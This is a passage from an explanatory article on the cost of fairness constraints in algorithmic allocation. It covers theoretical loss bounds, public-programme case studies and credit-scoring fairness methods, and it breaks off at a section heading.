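This product gives some simple upper limits. The share swapped is at most the selection rate, r, because a policy cannot replace more people than it selected. It is also at most 1 − r, because the replacements must come from the people the policy rejected, and at most the smaller group's share of the population, because every swap involves someone from each group. Each swap loses at most one person who has the outcome, so recall falls by no more than the smallest of these three shares divided by the base rate. One bad swap turns two correct decisions into mistakes, so the paper's limit on the loss of accuracy, which is the share swapped,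 looks too low by a factor of two.

These limits are very loose. For the agency, the limit on the fall in recall is 0.2 / 0.289, or 69 points, but the actual fall is 2.1 points. The limits become informative when an organisation selects almost nobody or almost everybody, or when one group is very small. An agency with places for 1% of the same applicants could lose at most 3.5 points of recall.

A small drop in recall can still mean losing a large share of a programme's value. With 10 places, the agency could reach at most 10 of its 289 people in need. Missing all 10 would lower recall by only 3.5 points, but the programme would have achieved nothing. Precision is a better measure here because, at fixed capacity, a fall of a quarter in precision cuts the gross benefit by a quarter. Low capacity sets no useful limit on that fall, since precision could still drop by up to 100 points.

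The table shows the difference for the agency's applicants. For each number of places, it compares the best policy overall with the best policy that has equal selection rates.

| Places | In need and reached, best policy | In need and reached, equal selection rates | People lost | Fall in recall (points) | Fall in precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 125 | 89 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
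| 200 | 134 | 128 | 6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 250 | 154 | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 450 | 234 | 225 | 9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 239 | 239 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the number of places increases from 50 to 200 and then 450, the loss of recall rises and the loss of precision falls. The losses of zero come from tied scores. With 125 places, for example, the agency can select 75 people from group A and 50 from group B, all of whom score at least 0.6. The best policy does no better, because it also has to choose among people who score 0.6.

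Goethals and colleagues found that the loss from a fairness adjustment typically follows a bell shape as the selection rate rises, though precision can also drop sharply at low rates. The loss is small at high selection rates because a good model has already selected most of the people with the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Those left over mostly lack it, so swapping them changes little. The loss tends to peak near the selection rate that an unconstrained classifier would produce. Much of the earlier research measured the loss at that rate, so its results probably overstate the loss for an organisation that can select far fewer or far more people.

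Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported in 2021 that the loss can be negligible in public programmes that select very few people. Goethals and colleagues partly agree. In their experiments, the loss was negligible when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was good enough. Under those conditions, each group has more than enough near-certain cases to fill its share of the places.

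### Losses on six datasets

The same researchers trained models on six public datasets and set thresholds for each group at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. The table gives the loss of precision in percentage points, averaged over those rates. The base-rate gap is the difference between the groups in how common the predicted outcome is.

| Data and predicted outcome | Disadvantaged group, share of data | Base-rate gap | Loss, equal selection rates | Loss, equal recall |
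|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income, US census | Women, 33% | 19.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS: low risk of reoffending | African American defendants, 60% | 24.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Dutch census: prestigious occupation | Women, 50% | 29.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Law school: passing the bar exam | Non-white students, 16% | 19.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CelebA: earrings in celebrity photos | Men, 39% | 29.8 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
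| Fitzpatrick17k: skin cancer in photos | People with black skin, 32% | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Most of these averages are small, but they include selection rates at which the loss must be close to zero, such as 100%, where every policy selects everyone. For four of the datasets, the loss of precision was highest at low selection rates. For the Dutch census it peaked at medium rates, and for the law students, 89% of whom pass the bar exam, it peaked at high rates. The datasets are standard test cases for fairness research, not records of actual decisions. In one, the outcome to predict is whether a person wears earrings.

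The datasets differ in too many ways for the table to show why their losses differ, so Goethals and colleagues changed one feature of the Adult data at a time. Narrowing the gap in base rates between the groups lowered the loss, especially under equal selection rates. This fits the skin cancer result, where the groups had similar base rates and the loss was close to zero. Shrinking the disadvantaged group also lowered the loss, because fewer places had to move between groups. The law school data have a small loss despite a large base-rate gap, probably because only a small share of the students are non-white.

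Adding random noise to everyone's data reduced the loss from fairness because it made the model worse at ranking people in both groups. When a model barely separates strong candidates from weak ones, replacing one candidate with another loses little value. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's data increased the loss, most of all under equal recall. The model then identifies fewer of that group's members who have the outcome, so equalizing recall requires either giving the group many extra places or accepting poor recall in both groups.

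A better model can raise the price of fairness. If the agency had 289 places and perfect predictions, the best policy would reach all 289 people in need. Equal selection rates would give 116 places to group B, which has only 97 people in need, so about 19 places would be wasted. With the agency's imperfect scores, equal selection rates lose nothing at this capacity, but either policy reaches only about 170 people. Even with equal selection rates, the worse model reaches about 100 fewer people, so its lower price of fairness is no reason to prefer it.

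The loss also depends on capacity. With 200 places and perfect predictions, the fairness adjustment would lose nothing, because each group has enough people in need to fill its share. With the imperfect scores, the adjustment means six fewer people in need get places.

Equalizing recall caused a smaller loss on average than equalizing selection rates in all six datasets, usually because it required fewer swaps. The exception, again, is when the model has much poorer information about one group. The size of the initial gap did not reliably predict the loss. At one capacity in the Adult data, the model's default selection was very unequal, yet correcting it lowered precision only a little.

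### Adding places instead of moving them

All of these losses come from moving places between groups while the total stays fixed. An agency that can find more money could instead leave group A's places alone and add places for group B.

The agency selects 25% of group A. Fifty more places for group B would bring its total to 100 out of 400, also 25%. Each person given a new place has a 0.4 probability of being in need, so 20 of the 50 are expected to be in need. Reaching them is worth €20,000, which equals the cost of the 50 places. The agency needs a larger budget, but expected value stays at €54,000 and nobody in group A loses a place. Equalising recall instead would take about 49 extra places, also with no net loss.

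The gain equals the cost only when the next people in line are at the break-even point. If each place cost €500 instead of €400, the same 50 places would cost €25,000 and still bring in €20,000, a net loss of €5,000. Even at €400 a place, the €20,000 spent might do more good in a different programme.

A cheaper version adds only enough places to reach as many people in need as before. With equal selection rates and 200 places, the agency reaches 128 people in need instead of 134. If additional places are split between the groups in proportion to their size, each reaches 0.52 people in need on average, so 12 more places, costing €4,800, would bring the total back to 134. Goethals and colleagues describe this kind of increase as a common political solution, because adding resources is often easier than asking the currently advantaged group to accept less.

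Levelling up means raising the worse-off group without lowering the other, while levelling down means making a group worse off solely to achieve equality. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise levelling down. Goethals and colleagues accept the criticism but argue that it does not apply in the same way when capacity is fixed, because one group can then gain places only if another loses them. They prove that maximising the worst-off group's recall under fixed capacity makes recall equal across groups. Leaving places empty to make the groups equal would still be levelling down.

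The number of places needed for levelling up depends on the metric. For equal selection rates, the number of extra places, as a share of the population, is at most g × r / (1 − g), where g is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. This maximum is 133 places for the agency, which needs only 50 because the formula covers the worst case, where group B starts with none. Equal recall has no such useful limit. If a model ranks the people in need at the bottom of their group, the organisation may have to select the entire group. Adding places may never achieve equal precision, because selecting more people from a group with a low base rate doesn't raise that base rate.

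### The worst possible loss

Another line of research asks how large the loss could ever be. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved the best-known limits in their 2011 paper, for n parties who share a resource and who could each obtain the same maximum benefit if the planner favoured them alone. Besides max-min fairness, which puts the worst-off party first, they considered proportional fairness, which picks the allocation that maximises the product of the parties' benefits. Any move away from the proportionally fair allocation produces percentage losses that add up to at least as much as the percentage gains. The limits on the share of total benefit lost are

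proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

max-min fairness: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

For two parties, the limits are 8.6% for proportional fairness and 11.1% for max-min fairness. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) later showed that the proportional fairness limit is slightly too high unless n, the number of parties, is a square number. The exact figure for two parties is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%. The max-min limit was already exact for parties with equal maximum benefits.

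| Parties | Proportional fairness, 2011 limit | Proportional fairness, exact limit | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The limits rise with the number of parties because a planner who cares only about the total can give the resource to the few who use it best. Suppose four parties share one unit of a resource, and each can gain at most one unit of benefit. Two of them need half a unit of the resource to gain the full benefit, and the other two need a whole unit. The largest total benefit is 2, reached by serving only the first two. Proportional fairness gives everyone a quarter of the resource, for benefits of ½, ½, ¼ and ¼. The total falls to 1.5, and this 25% loss is the limit for proportional fairness with four parties. Max-min fairness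 gives everyone a benefit of ⅓ and loses 33%.

In most decision policies, the maximum benefits are unequal. The agency would reach 122 people in need if it gave all 200 places to group A, and 77 if it gave them all to group B. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* also covers this case and finds that the limit on the loss is highest when one party could gain a great deal and the others very little. With two parties, it approaches 50%. For maximums of 122 and 77, the formula gives a limit of 18.5% for proportional fairness. The agency's proportionally fair policy makes 45 swaps and reaches 125 people instead of 134, so the actual loss is 6.7%.

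Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, derive a limit for a problem like policing, where a city divides officers among districts. Their fairness requirement is a form of equal recall, under which a person who commits a crime should be about equally likely to be caught in any district. The limit applies if officers stop people at random. To catch the most offenders, the city would then send every officer to the district with the highest crime rate. To be fair, it has to spread them in proportion to population. The number caught under the best policy divided by the number caught under the fair one is at most

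M / (m₁ + α(M − m₁))

Here M is the city's population, m₁ is the population of the district with the highest crime rate, and α is the difference between districts that the city will tolerate. With 21 districts of equal size, the ratio can be as high as 21 if the city tolerates no difference, and as high as 7 if it tolerates a difference of 10 percentage points.

The paper also measured the loss using crimes reported in Philadelphia's 21 police districts between 2006 and 2016, and found it small in most cases. Tolerating a difference of 10 points was enough to avoid any loss with 50 officers, and 4 points was enough with 400. Much of the loss at stricter settings came from rounding, since a city can't send half an officer to a district and may have to leave some officers unassigned.

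The Philadelphia experiment does not directly test the limit, because it assumed that officers find offenders without error. The city had about 564 reported crimes a day, so under that assumption almost any officer would find an offender wherever the city sent them. This largely explains why the loss was small. If officers instead stopped people at random, the loss in the same city could be far larger.

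### Metrics with no limit

Under some group metrics, a policy can lose almost all of its value in the worst case, even with only two groups. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, trace this loss to information gaps, where a model identifies high-risk people much better in one group than in another. They prove that when such groups have equal base rates, equal recall gives the group that the model has less information about a selection rate at least as high as the other group's. Equal recall is therefore stricter than equal selection rates in these cases.

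In an extreme case, a programme has 100 places for two groups of 10,000 people, each with 100 in need. In the first group, the scores identify everyone in need. In the second, they carry no information, so everyone scores 0.01. The best policy gives all the places to the first group and reaches 100 people. Equal recall gives 99 places to the second group and one to the first, and reaches about two people in total. If need were ten times rarer, equal recall would reach about 0.2 people. Equal recall therefore doesn't guarantee any fixed share of the best policy's value.

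Max-min fairness fails in the same way here. The 11.1% limit for two parties does not apply, because it assumes that both could gain equally from the resource. In this example, 100 places can reach 100 people in the first group but only one in the second.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two requirements that avoid such a collapse. One is a version of proportional fairness that weights each group by its size. For two groups of equal size, it always keeps at least half of the best result. The other, achievable equal opportunity, replaces the denominator of recall with the number of people the programme could have reached in a group by giving that group every place. With m groups, it keeps at least 1/m of the best result. Equal selection rates also keep at least half for two groups of equal size, because each group's strongest candidates fill half of the places.

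| Requirement | Guaranteed share of best result, two equal-sized groups | People reached in the extreme example (best: 100) | People reached by the agency (best: 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Half | 50.5 | 128.0 |
| Equal recall | None | 2.0 | 128.4 |
| Max-min fairness, per group member | None | 2.0 | 125.0 |
| Proportional fairness, weighted by size | Half | 50.5 | 130.0 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | Half | 50.5 | 125.7 |

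The guarantees are a poor guide to how much the agency would lose. Equal recall has no guarantee, yet the agency would lose 5.6 people under it, fewer than the 8.3 it would lose under achievable equal opportunity. If it gave every place to one group, the agency could reach 79% of the people in need in group B but only 64% of those in group A, so achievable equal opportunity moves more places to group B than equal recall does.

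A worst-case limit doesn't show how often the bad cases occur. A low limit can reassure a planner, as with two parties who could gain equally. When the limit is high or missing, the planner should check whether the model predicts much worse for one group than for another.

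## Small losses in public programmes

Several teams have estimated how much value an ordinary programme loses under a fairness requirement, using real records of people who later went to jail, dropped out of school or found work. Most found small losses, but not all for the same reason.

### Three fewer people in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office prosecutes misdemeanours, and some people face repeated charges, often because of homelessness, addiction or mental illness. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions*, describe their work with a unit there that prepares social service plans for such people in advance. If a person returns with a new case, prosecutors can offer the plan instead of an ordinary sentence. Each plan takes a lot of staff time, so the researchers assumed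 the unit could prepare only 150.

At the start of 2017, the office had records of 415,614 people with more than one previous case or jail booking. Over the next six months, 18,374 of them (4.4%) had a new case or booking. Of the 150 people the model ranked highest, 109 had one, a precision of 72.7%.

The researchers chose recall as their fairness metric because, as at the employment agency, the serious mistake is missing someone who needs help. Recall was below 1% in every group, because there were only 150 plans for more than 18,000 people. It was similar for black and white people but considerably lower for Hispanic people.

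With the number of plans fixed at 150, using a different cut-off for each group equalised recall and lowered precision to 70.7%. The unit would then reach 106 people instead of 109, a loss of 2.8%. Alternatively, the unit could keep everyone in the original 150 and add people from the under-represented groups, which would take 218 plans.

If the plans work equally well for everyone, equal recall leaves existing gaps between groups unchanged, because it helps each group in proportion to its need. The researchers also proposed a more ambitious requirement that sets recall in proportion to each group's rate of return, which would narrow those gaps over time. This version needed 228 plans. With capacity fixed at 150 plans, its precision was 70.7%, the same as under equal recall, but the two requirements helped different people. Equal recall gave black people fewer plans than the original list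 did, while the proportional version gave them about as many as the original.

The team seems to have set the group cut-offs and measured the two-point loss on the same six months of data, but a real programme has to set its cut-offs before anyone knows who will return.

### Four programmes, tested on later data

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) fixed this problem and extended the test to four more settings.

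| Programme | Places | Outcome predicted | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | Jail booking within a year | 12% | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 | Safety violation within a year | 43% | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention, San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 | Student does not return next year | 25% | Students old for their grade and others |
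| School crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 | Project not fully funded within four months | 24% | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils |

The first three came from projects with government agencies. For the fourth, the researchers used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations, and imagined a service that could advise 1,000 struggling projects.

Each test used three cohorts in chronological order. In El Salvador, for example, the researchers trained models on earlier students, then used the next year's students to choose a model and calculate how many places each group needed for equal recall. They retrained the model with that year's data, ranked a third year's students, and gave each group its calculated number of places. None of these choices used the third year's outcomes. The researchers repeated the test by moving all three cohorts forward in time,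 which gave five test cohorts in El Salvador, nine in San Jose and ten in each of the other two settings.

Before the adjustment, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador was as much as 250%. A 50% gap would arise, for example, if a programme reached 15% of one group and 10% of the other.

The first experiment compared many models with and without the adjustment on a single Johnson County test cohort. Precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. On a list of 500 people, that is an average of 0.3 fewer people correctly selected, and for most models a change of no more than about four people in either direction. The average includes weak models that no agency would use, and these lose little from swaps.

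The main comparison used only the models that the researchers would have chosen in practice. In all four settings, the adjustment narrowed the gap in recall considerably, and precision differed by no more than one percentage point. None of the differences in precision was close to statistically significant (p = 0.84 in Johnson County, 0.47 in San Jose, 0.71 in El Salvador and 0.83 for crowdfunding).

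More complicated methods did no better. The researchers built a composite that used whichever model performed best in each group. Its overall precision was similar to a single model's, but it was worse at equalising recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each Johnson County cohort. The likely reason is overfitting. When many models are compared on a small group, the best score is partly due to chance, so it overstates that model's precision. The researchers then reserve too few places for the group, and its recall in the next cohort falls short. When they resampled the data to make Hispanic people more than 20% of the population, the composite did about as well as a single model.

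They also tried a method that limits the gap in recall during training. When they selected the 500 people with the highest scores, the gap was no smaller than with an ordinary model. The method limits the gap at its own cut-off, which may be far from the 500th person.

### How much a small difference can hide

A p-value of 0.47 means that if the adjustment had no effect on precision, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 47% of the time. It doesn't show that the effect is zero. With only five to ten cohorts, a test can easily miss a modest loss. If the loss varied between cohorts with a standard deviation of two points, the 95% confidence interval from nine cohorts would extend about 1.5 points either side of the average. Even an observed average loss of zero would then be compatible with a true loss of one point. To support a claim of equal precision, researchers would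 need to choose a margin in advance, such as half a point, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

The size of the differences is better evidence than the p-values. Even so, one percentage point of precision means five people on a list of 500 and 100 students on a list of 10,000. In El Salvador, the model's precision was roughly double the base rate of 25%, so a list of 10,000 would include about 5,000 future dropouts. Missing 100 of them would be a 2% loss.

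The loss is a larger share of net value if places are expensive. Under the employment agency's values, where reaching someone in need is worth €1,000 and each place costs €400, the El Salvador programme would have a net value of €1 million. Missing 100 more students would cost €100,000, or 10% of that. This assumes a one-point difference, the largest that Rodolfa and colleagues observed in any setting, so the actual loss may be much smaller. But whether a difference of that size is negligible depends on the programme's costs.

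Precision also counts the correctly targeted people a programme reaches, whether or not it helps them. Suppose mental health outreach prevents a jail booking for 30% of the people it correctly targets in one group and 20% in another. Moving 50 correctly targeted places from the first group to the second would prevent five fewer bookings, and the reverse move would prevent five more, but precision would stay the same in both cases. The Los Angeles paper assumes that its programme works equally well for everyone and says this assumption needs checking.

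All five cases come from overlapping teams, concern help for people, schools or buildings, and use recall as the fairness metric. Rodolfa and colleagues present their results as counterexamples to the belief that fairness must involve a large loss of accuracy. A few good counterexamples can refute that belief, but they can't show how often the loss is small.

### Why precision barely moved

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two explanations for the small losses and leave testing them to later work. One is that the programmes had few places. This puts the cut-off high in the ranking, where many people just above and below it have the outcome being predicted, so equalising recall mostly replaces one person in need with another. On this view, losses should be larger in programmes with more places.

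The numbers fit the first part of this explanation. In El Salvador, about 75,000 of the 300,000 students in a cohort would drop out, but the programme had only 10,000 places. San Jose had roughly 2,000 properties with violations for 500 inspections, and Los Angeles had more than 100 returning people for every plan. Goethals and colleagues found negligible losses under much the same conditions.

But a short list does not by itself keep the loss small. In most of the datasets that Goethals and colleagues studied, precision fell most at low selection rates. Rodolfa and colleagues also varied the length of the Johnson County list, and precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every length they tried. Their first explanation predicts that the loss grows with the number of places, but it did not grow over that range.

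Their second explanation is that the models worked about equally well across groups, so there was no large information gap of the kind Bachmat and Livni Navon blame for extreme losses. This similarity probably matters at least as much as the number of places. An agency can check for an information gap by comparing precision near the top of each group's list.

### Job programmes in Switzerland

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit to people directly. It uses records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The options were vocational, computer and language courses, job search help, employment programmes, or no programme. Value is the average number of months people spent in work over the 31 months after a programme began, which the researchers estimated for each person and option.

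Their fairness requirement is that a person's assigned programme should be independent of gender and nationality. This extends equal selection rates to a choice among several options. They measured departures from independence with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The table gives results for people whose records were not used to build the policies.

| Policy | Months in work | Cramér's V |
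|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| The same, adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Simple rules that use gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Simple rules that ignore them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Simple rules, adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

The simple rules are short decision trees based on factors such as age, past earnings and whether the person has a degree. To adjust them, the researchers ranked people within their own gender and nationality group, much as Feldman and colleagues proposed for defendants. They then converted the rules back into actual ages and earnings, with separate thresholds for each group.

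For the policy with the highest value, the price of fairness is 0.022 months, or about two thirds of a day in work per person. That is 0.12% of the best value, 0.6% of the best policy's gain over the caseworkers' decisions, and 7% of its gain over sending everyone on a computer course.

The last comparison helps explain why the fairness adjustment reduces value so little. Sending everyone on the same course satisfies the requirement perfectly and is worth only 0.30 months less than the best policy, so the loss from fairness in this sense could never have exceeded 1.7% of the best value. Restricting the policy to simple rules lost about 0.27 months, 12 times as much as the fairness adjustment, and the resulting policy was hardly better than sending everyone on the computer course.

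None of these policies had a capacity limit. In reality, caseworkers sent about a quarter of people to a programme and 1.4% to computer courses. The simulated policies sent everyone to a programme, in most cases a computer course. Giving one person a place therefore didn't take one from anyone else, so the result provides little evidence about the price of fairness when places are scarce.

The fairness gain also depends on what the adjusted rules are compared with. The adjusted simple rules have a Cramér's V of 0.077, far below that of the unadjusted rules but slightly above that of the caseworkers' own decisions. The adjustment worked better when Bearth and colleagues counted only employment in the second year, or only in the last 12 months. Both times it reduced Cramér's V from more than 0.35 to less than 0.03, while losing less than 0.2% of the value of rules that ignored gender and nationality.

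Individuals can gain or lose even when the average does not change. Bearth and colleagues compared the adjusted simple rules with the ones that ignored gender and nationality, and grouped people by how much their expected time in work changed. About 90% were in a group with no change on average. Another 577 people lost expected time in work, including 185 who lost an average of 2.2 months each, and 595 gained, including 196 who gained about two months each. In total, the losses came to roughly 790 months of work and the gains to about 760.

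Winners and losers were both older than the people whose prospects did not change, at about 42 on average compared with 36, and had earned far less before losing their jobs. Losers more often lived in big cities and tended to have had more spells of unemployment. The adjustment therefore mainly moved benefits among people who were already in a weak position.

### The same records with limited places

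Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, used the same Swiss records but kept each programme at its real capacity. They ranked people by predicted risk of long-term unemployment, meaning 12 more months without work. In one version of their simulation, each person in turn got the most effective programme that still had room.

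The study compared ordinary risk scores with scores adjusted towards equal recall for women and men. Before any change in policy, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

| Places | Risk scores | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | Ordinary | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| As in 2003 | Adjusted for equal recall | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
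| Five times as many | Ordinary | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Adjusted for equal recall | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The adjustment left a wider gender gap than the ordinary scores did. At the existing capacity, the gap was also slightly wider than it had been to begin with. Women had a higher risk of long-term unemployment, so the ordinary scores put more of them near the front of the queue. Equalising recall lowered women's scores and moved some effective courses from women to men. Equal recall had a similar effect on Black patients in the hospital programme that Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied.

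Zezulka and Genin conclude that fairness constraints also weaken efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall. That effect is hard to see in this version of the simulation. Given that women made up 44% of the sample, the overall rate is about 38.6% with either set of scores at the existing capacity, and within 0.1 points of 34.6% with five times as many places. The price of fairness was close to zero, but the fairness requirement reduced the equality that the programme might have achieved.

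### Scrubbers on power plants

Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) found a clearer loss in an environmental study, *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*. They asked which of 459 American coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers, devices that remove most of the sulphur dioxide from emissions. They estimated the effect on deaths among people covered by Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, in 35,036 postal areas. They divided the areas into two groups, the poorest quarter and the rest.

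Nearly every scrubber saved lives, but poorer areas gained less. The researchers looked for the policy with the smallest difference in benefit between poorer and less poor areas. They considered only policies where, within the budget, neither group could gain more without the other gaining less. The policy they found prevented fewer deaths overall than the policy with the greatest total benefit, and less poor areas in particular gained less from it.

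Kim and colleagues also expressed the price of fairness as a larger budget. Fitting every plant would cost about $48.8 billion. If the government had planned to spend 20% of that sum on the best policy, it would need 30% to switch to the fairer policy without making the less poor areas worse off. The researchers tested budgets mostly in steps of ten percentage points, so the extra cost could be anything up to about $4.9 billion. Even with the larger budget, the gap between the groups was wider than under the fair policy without this protection for the less poor areas.

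Fairness is harder to achieve here than in a training programme because the government cannot direct a scrubber's benefits to one group. Wind carries pollution from one plant to many places, rich and poor, so each scrubber affects both groups. An employment agency can choose the strongest candidates from each group separately, but a regulator has to choose among plants where a scrubber would benefit a fixed mix of the two groups.

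### Broward County on the same scale

These results seem inconsistent with those from Broward County, where equal detention rates raised estimated violent crime by 9%. Part of the difference is that the two measures have different denominators. The Broward figure is a rise in missed cases, while Rodolfa and colleagues reported precision, which describes the people a programme selects.

Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of the 1,000 would commit a violent crime if released. The best policy detains 80 of those 150 and releases the other 70. A 9% rise in violent crime then means releasing 6.3 more. The table compares this hypothetical court with the Los Angeles programme under equal recall and the employment agency under equal selection rates.

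| | Los Angeles | Employment agency | Invented court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with the outcome selected | 3 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Fall in precision (points) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Fall in the number selected who have the outcome | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Rise in the number missed | 0.02% | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The court loses about as much precision as Los Angeles does, but its loss is hundreds of times larger when measured by the number of people missed, because Los Angeles misses more than 18,000 people with or without the adjustment.

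The choice of denominator explains only part of the difference. With its fairness adjustment, the court still detains 7.9% fewer dangerous defendants, while Los Angeles misses 2.8% of the people it would otherwise have reached. A fall of two percentage points is a larger proportional loss when precision is 27% than when it is 73%.

Capacity and the predicted outcome explain some of the remaining difference. Broward County's policies detained 30% of defendants, while the programme in El Salvador selected about 3% of students and the one in Los Angeles selected fewer than one person in 2,000. The outcome in Broward County was also narrower, covering only arrests for violent crime rather than every new case or booking. The invented court has two places for each person with the outcome, so it has to go far down its list, where one group may have few high-risk people left to detain. In Los Angeles,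 every group still had many likely returners below the cut-off.

The fairness requirements also differed. The small losses in Los Angeles and the four later programmes came from requiring equal recall. This usually leads to smaller losses than requiring equal selection rates, which produced the 9% figure for Broward County.

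## Profit lost in lending and commerce

Banks and shops measure results in money, whereas public programmes usually count the people they reach. A business's mistakes can have very unequal costs. A lender forgoes the interest when it rejects someone who would have repaid, but it can lose part or all of the loan when a borrower defaults. The price of a fairness adjustment therefore depends on how many decisions it changes and which kind of mistake it adds.

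### A profit formula for loans

The main early benchmark for lending comes from Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*. They measure profit as

∫₀¹ [C × (π₁(1 − F₁(τ)) − π₁F₁(τ)) − B × π₀(1 − F₀(τ))] f(B) dB

Here π₁ is the share of applicants who would repay and π₀ the share who would default. F₁(τ) and F₀(τ) are the shares of these two groups, respectively, that the lender rejects because their scores are at or below the cut-off τ. C is the interest on a repaid loan and B is the loss when a borrower defaults, both as a share of the amount lent.

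The researchers set C at 0.2664. They treat B as random, with distribution f: in 55% of defaults the lender loses nothing, in 10% it loses the whole loan, and in the other 35% the loss is spread evenly between those extremes. The average loss is 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.275. For a fixed cut-off, only that average matters, so the formula simplifies to

0.2664 × (good applicants accepted − good applicants rejected) − 0.275 × bad applicants accepted

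where "good" applicants are those who would repay, and each term is a share of all applicants.

The formula subtracts the interest the lender could have earned on good applicants it rejected. This makes a fairness adjustment look more expensive than it would in the lender's accounts. Suppose 100 people apply for loans of €1,000, and 80 of them would repay. The lender accepts 70 of the 80, along with 10 people who will default. It earns €18,648 in interest and loses €2,750, leaving €15,898. The formula deducts another €2,664 for the 10 good applicants the lender rejected, leaving €13,234.

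If a fairness adjustment replaces five good borrowers with five who default, the lender's actual earnings fall by €2,707, or 17%, while profit calculated by the formula falls by €4,039, or 31%. The formula also lowers the chance of repayment at which a loan breaks even, from 51% in cash terms to 34%.

Kozodoi and colleagues took the values of B and C from earlier research and applied them to every dataset, so their profit figures are estimates rather than any lender's recorded profits. The formula also uses the same interest rate for every borrower, whereas many lenders charge riskier borrowers more.

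### Eight methods on seven credit datasets

The seven datasets ranged from 1,000 to 307,511 loan applications, with default rates of 4% to 33%. Two came from financial institutions in the UK and the Benelux countries, and the others were public. The protected group was applicants under 25, who made up 2% to 20% of each dataset.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained their models on 60% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. They compared each fairness method with a model that had no fairness requirement. Methods that change the data or the outputs need an underlying model, so the researchers tried each one with four types of model, from logistic regression to gradient boosting.

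Their preferred fairness measure, which they call separation, is half the absolute value of the sum of two gaps between younger and older applicants, in recall (here, the share of good applicants who get a loan) and in the false positive rate (the share of future defaulters who get one). The table gives average changes relative to the ordinary model.

| Method | What it changes | Profit | Error-rate gap |
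|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Training | −4.3% | 9.4% narrower |
| Meta fair algorithm | Training | −7.3% | 20.9% wider |
| Disparate impact remover | Data | −10.6% | 4.5% narrower |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | −13.9% | 3.0% narrower |
| Reweighing | Data | −23.0% | 61.2% narrower |
| Platt scaling | Outputs | −27.0% | 108.5% wider |
| Reject option classification | Outputs | −30.7% | 74.6% narrower |
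| Equalised odds processor | Outputs | −59.7% | 11.1% wider |
| Average | | −22.1% | 1.5% narrower |

Quoting the average of −22% as the price of fairness in lending would be a mistake, because the eight methods hardly narrowed the error-rate gap on average, and three widened it. The equalised odds processor lost almost 60% of profit and made error rates less equal. It narrowed the gap in selection rates by 26%, but reject option classification narrowed that gap by 75% and lost half as much profit, so most of the 60% loss reflects a poor method.

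Platt scaling, which recalibrates the scores within each group, also reduced profit, by 27%. This happened even though the model ranked applicants almost as well afterwards and recalibration should help a lender that wants accurate probabilities. The rescaled scores probably put some applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off.

Even the most effective method, reject option classification, may have lost more profit than it needed to. It takes the applicants with the least certain predictions, those scoring in a band around 0.5, then accepts the ones from the protected group and rejects the rest. This amounts to a separate threshold for each group, but the band is always centred on 0.5, whereas the break-even point under the profit formula is 0.34.

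The prejudice remover, at the other end of the table, adds a penalty during training when predictions reveal an applicant's group. The researchers chose the size of the penalty to maximise profit, which helps explain why this method lost little profit and did little to improve fairness.

### The frontier between profit and equal error rates

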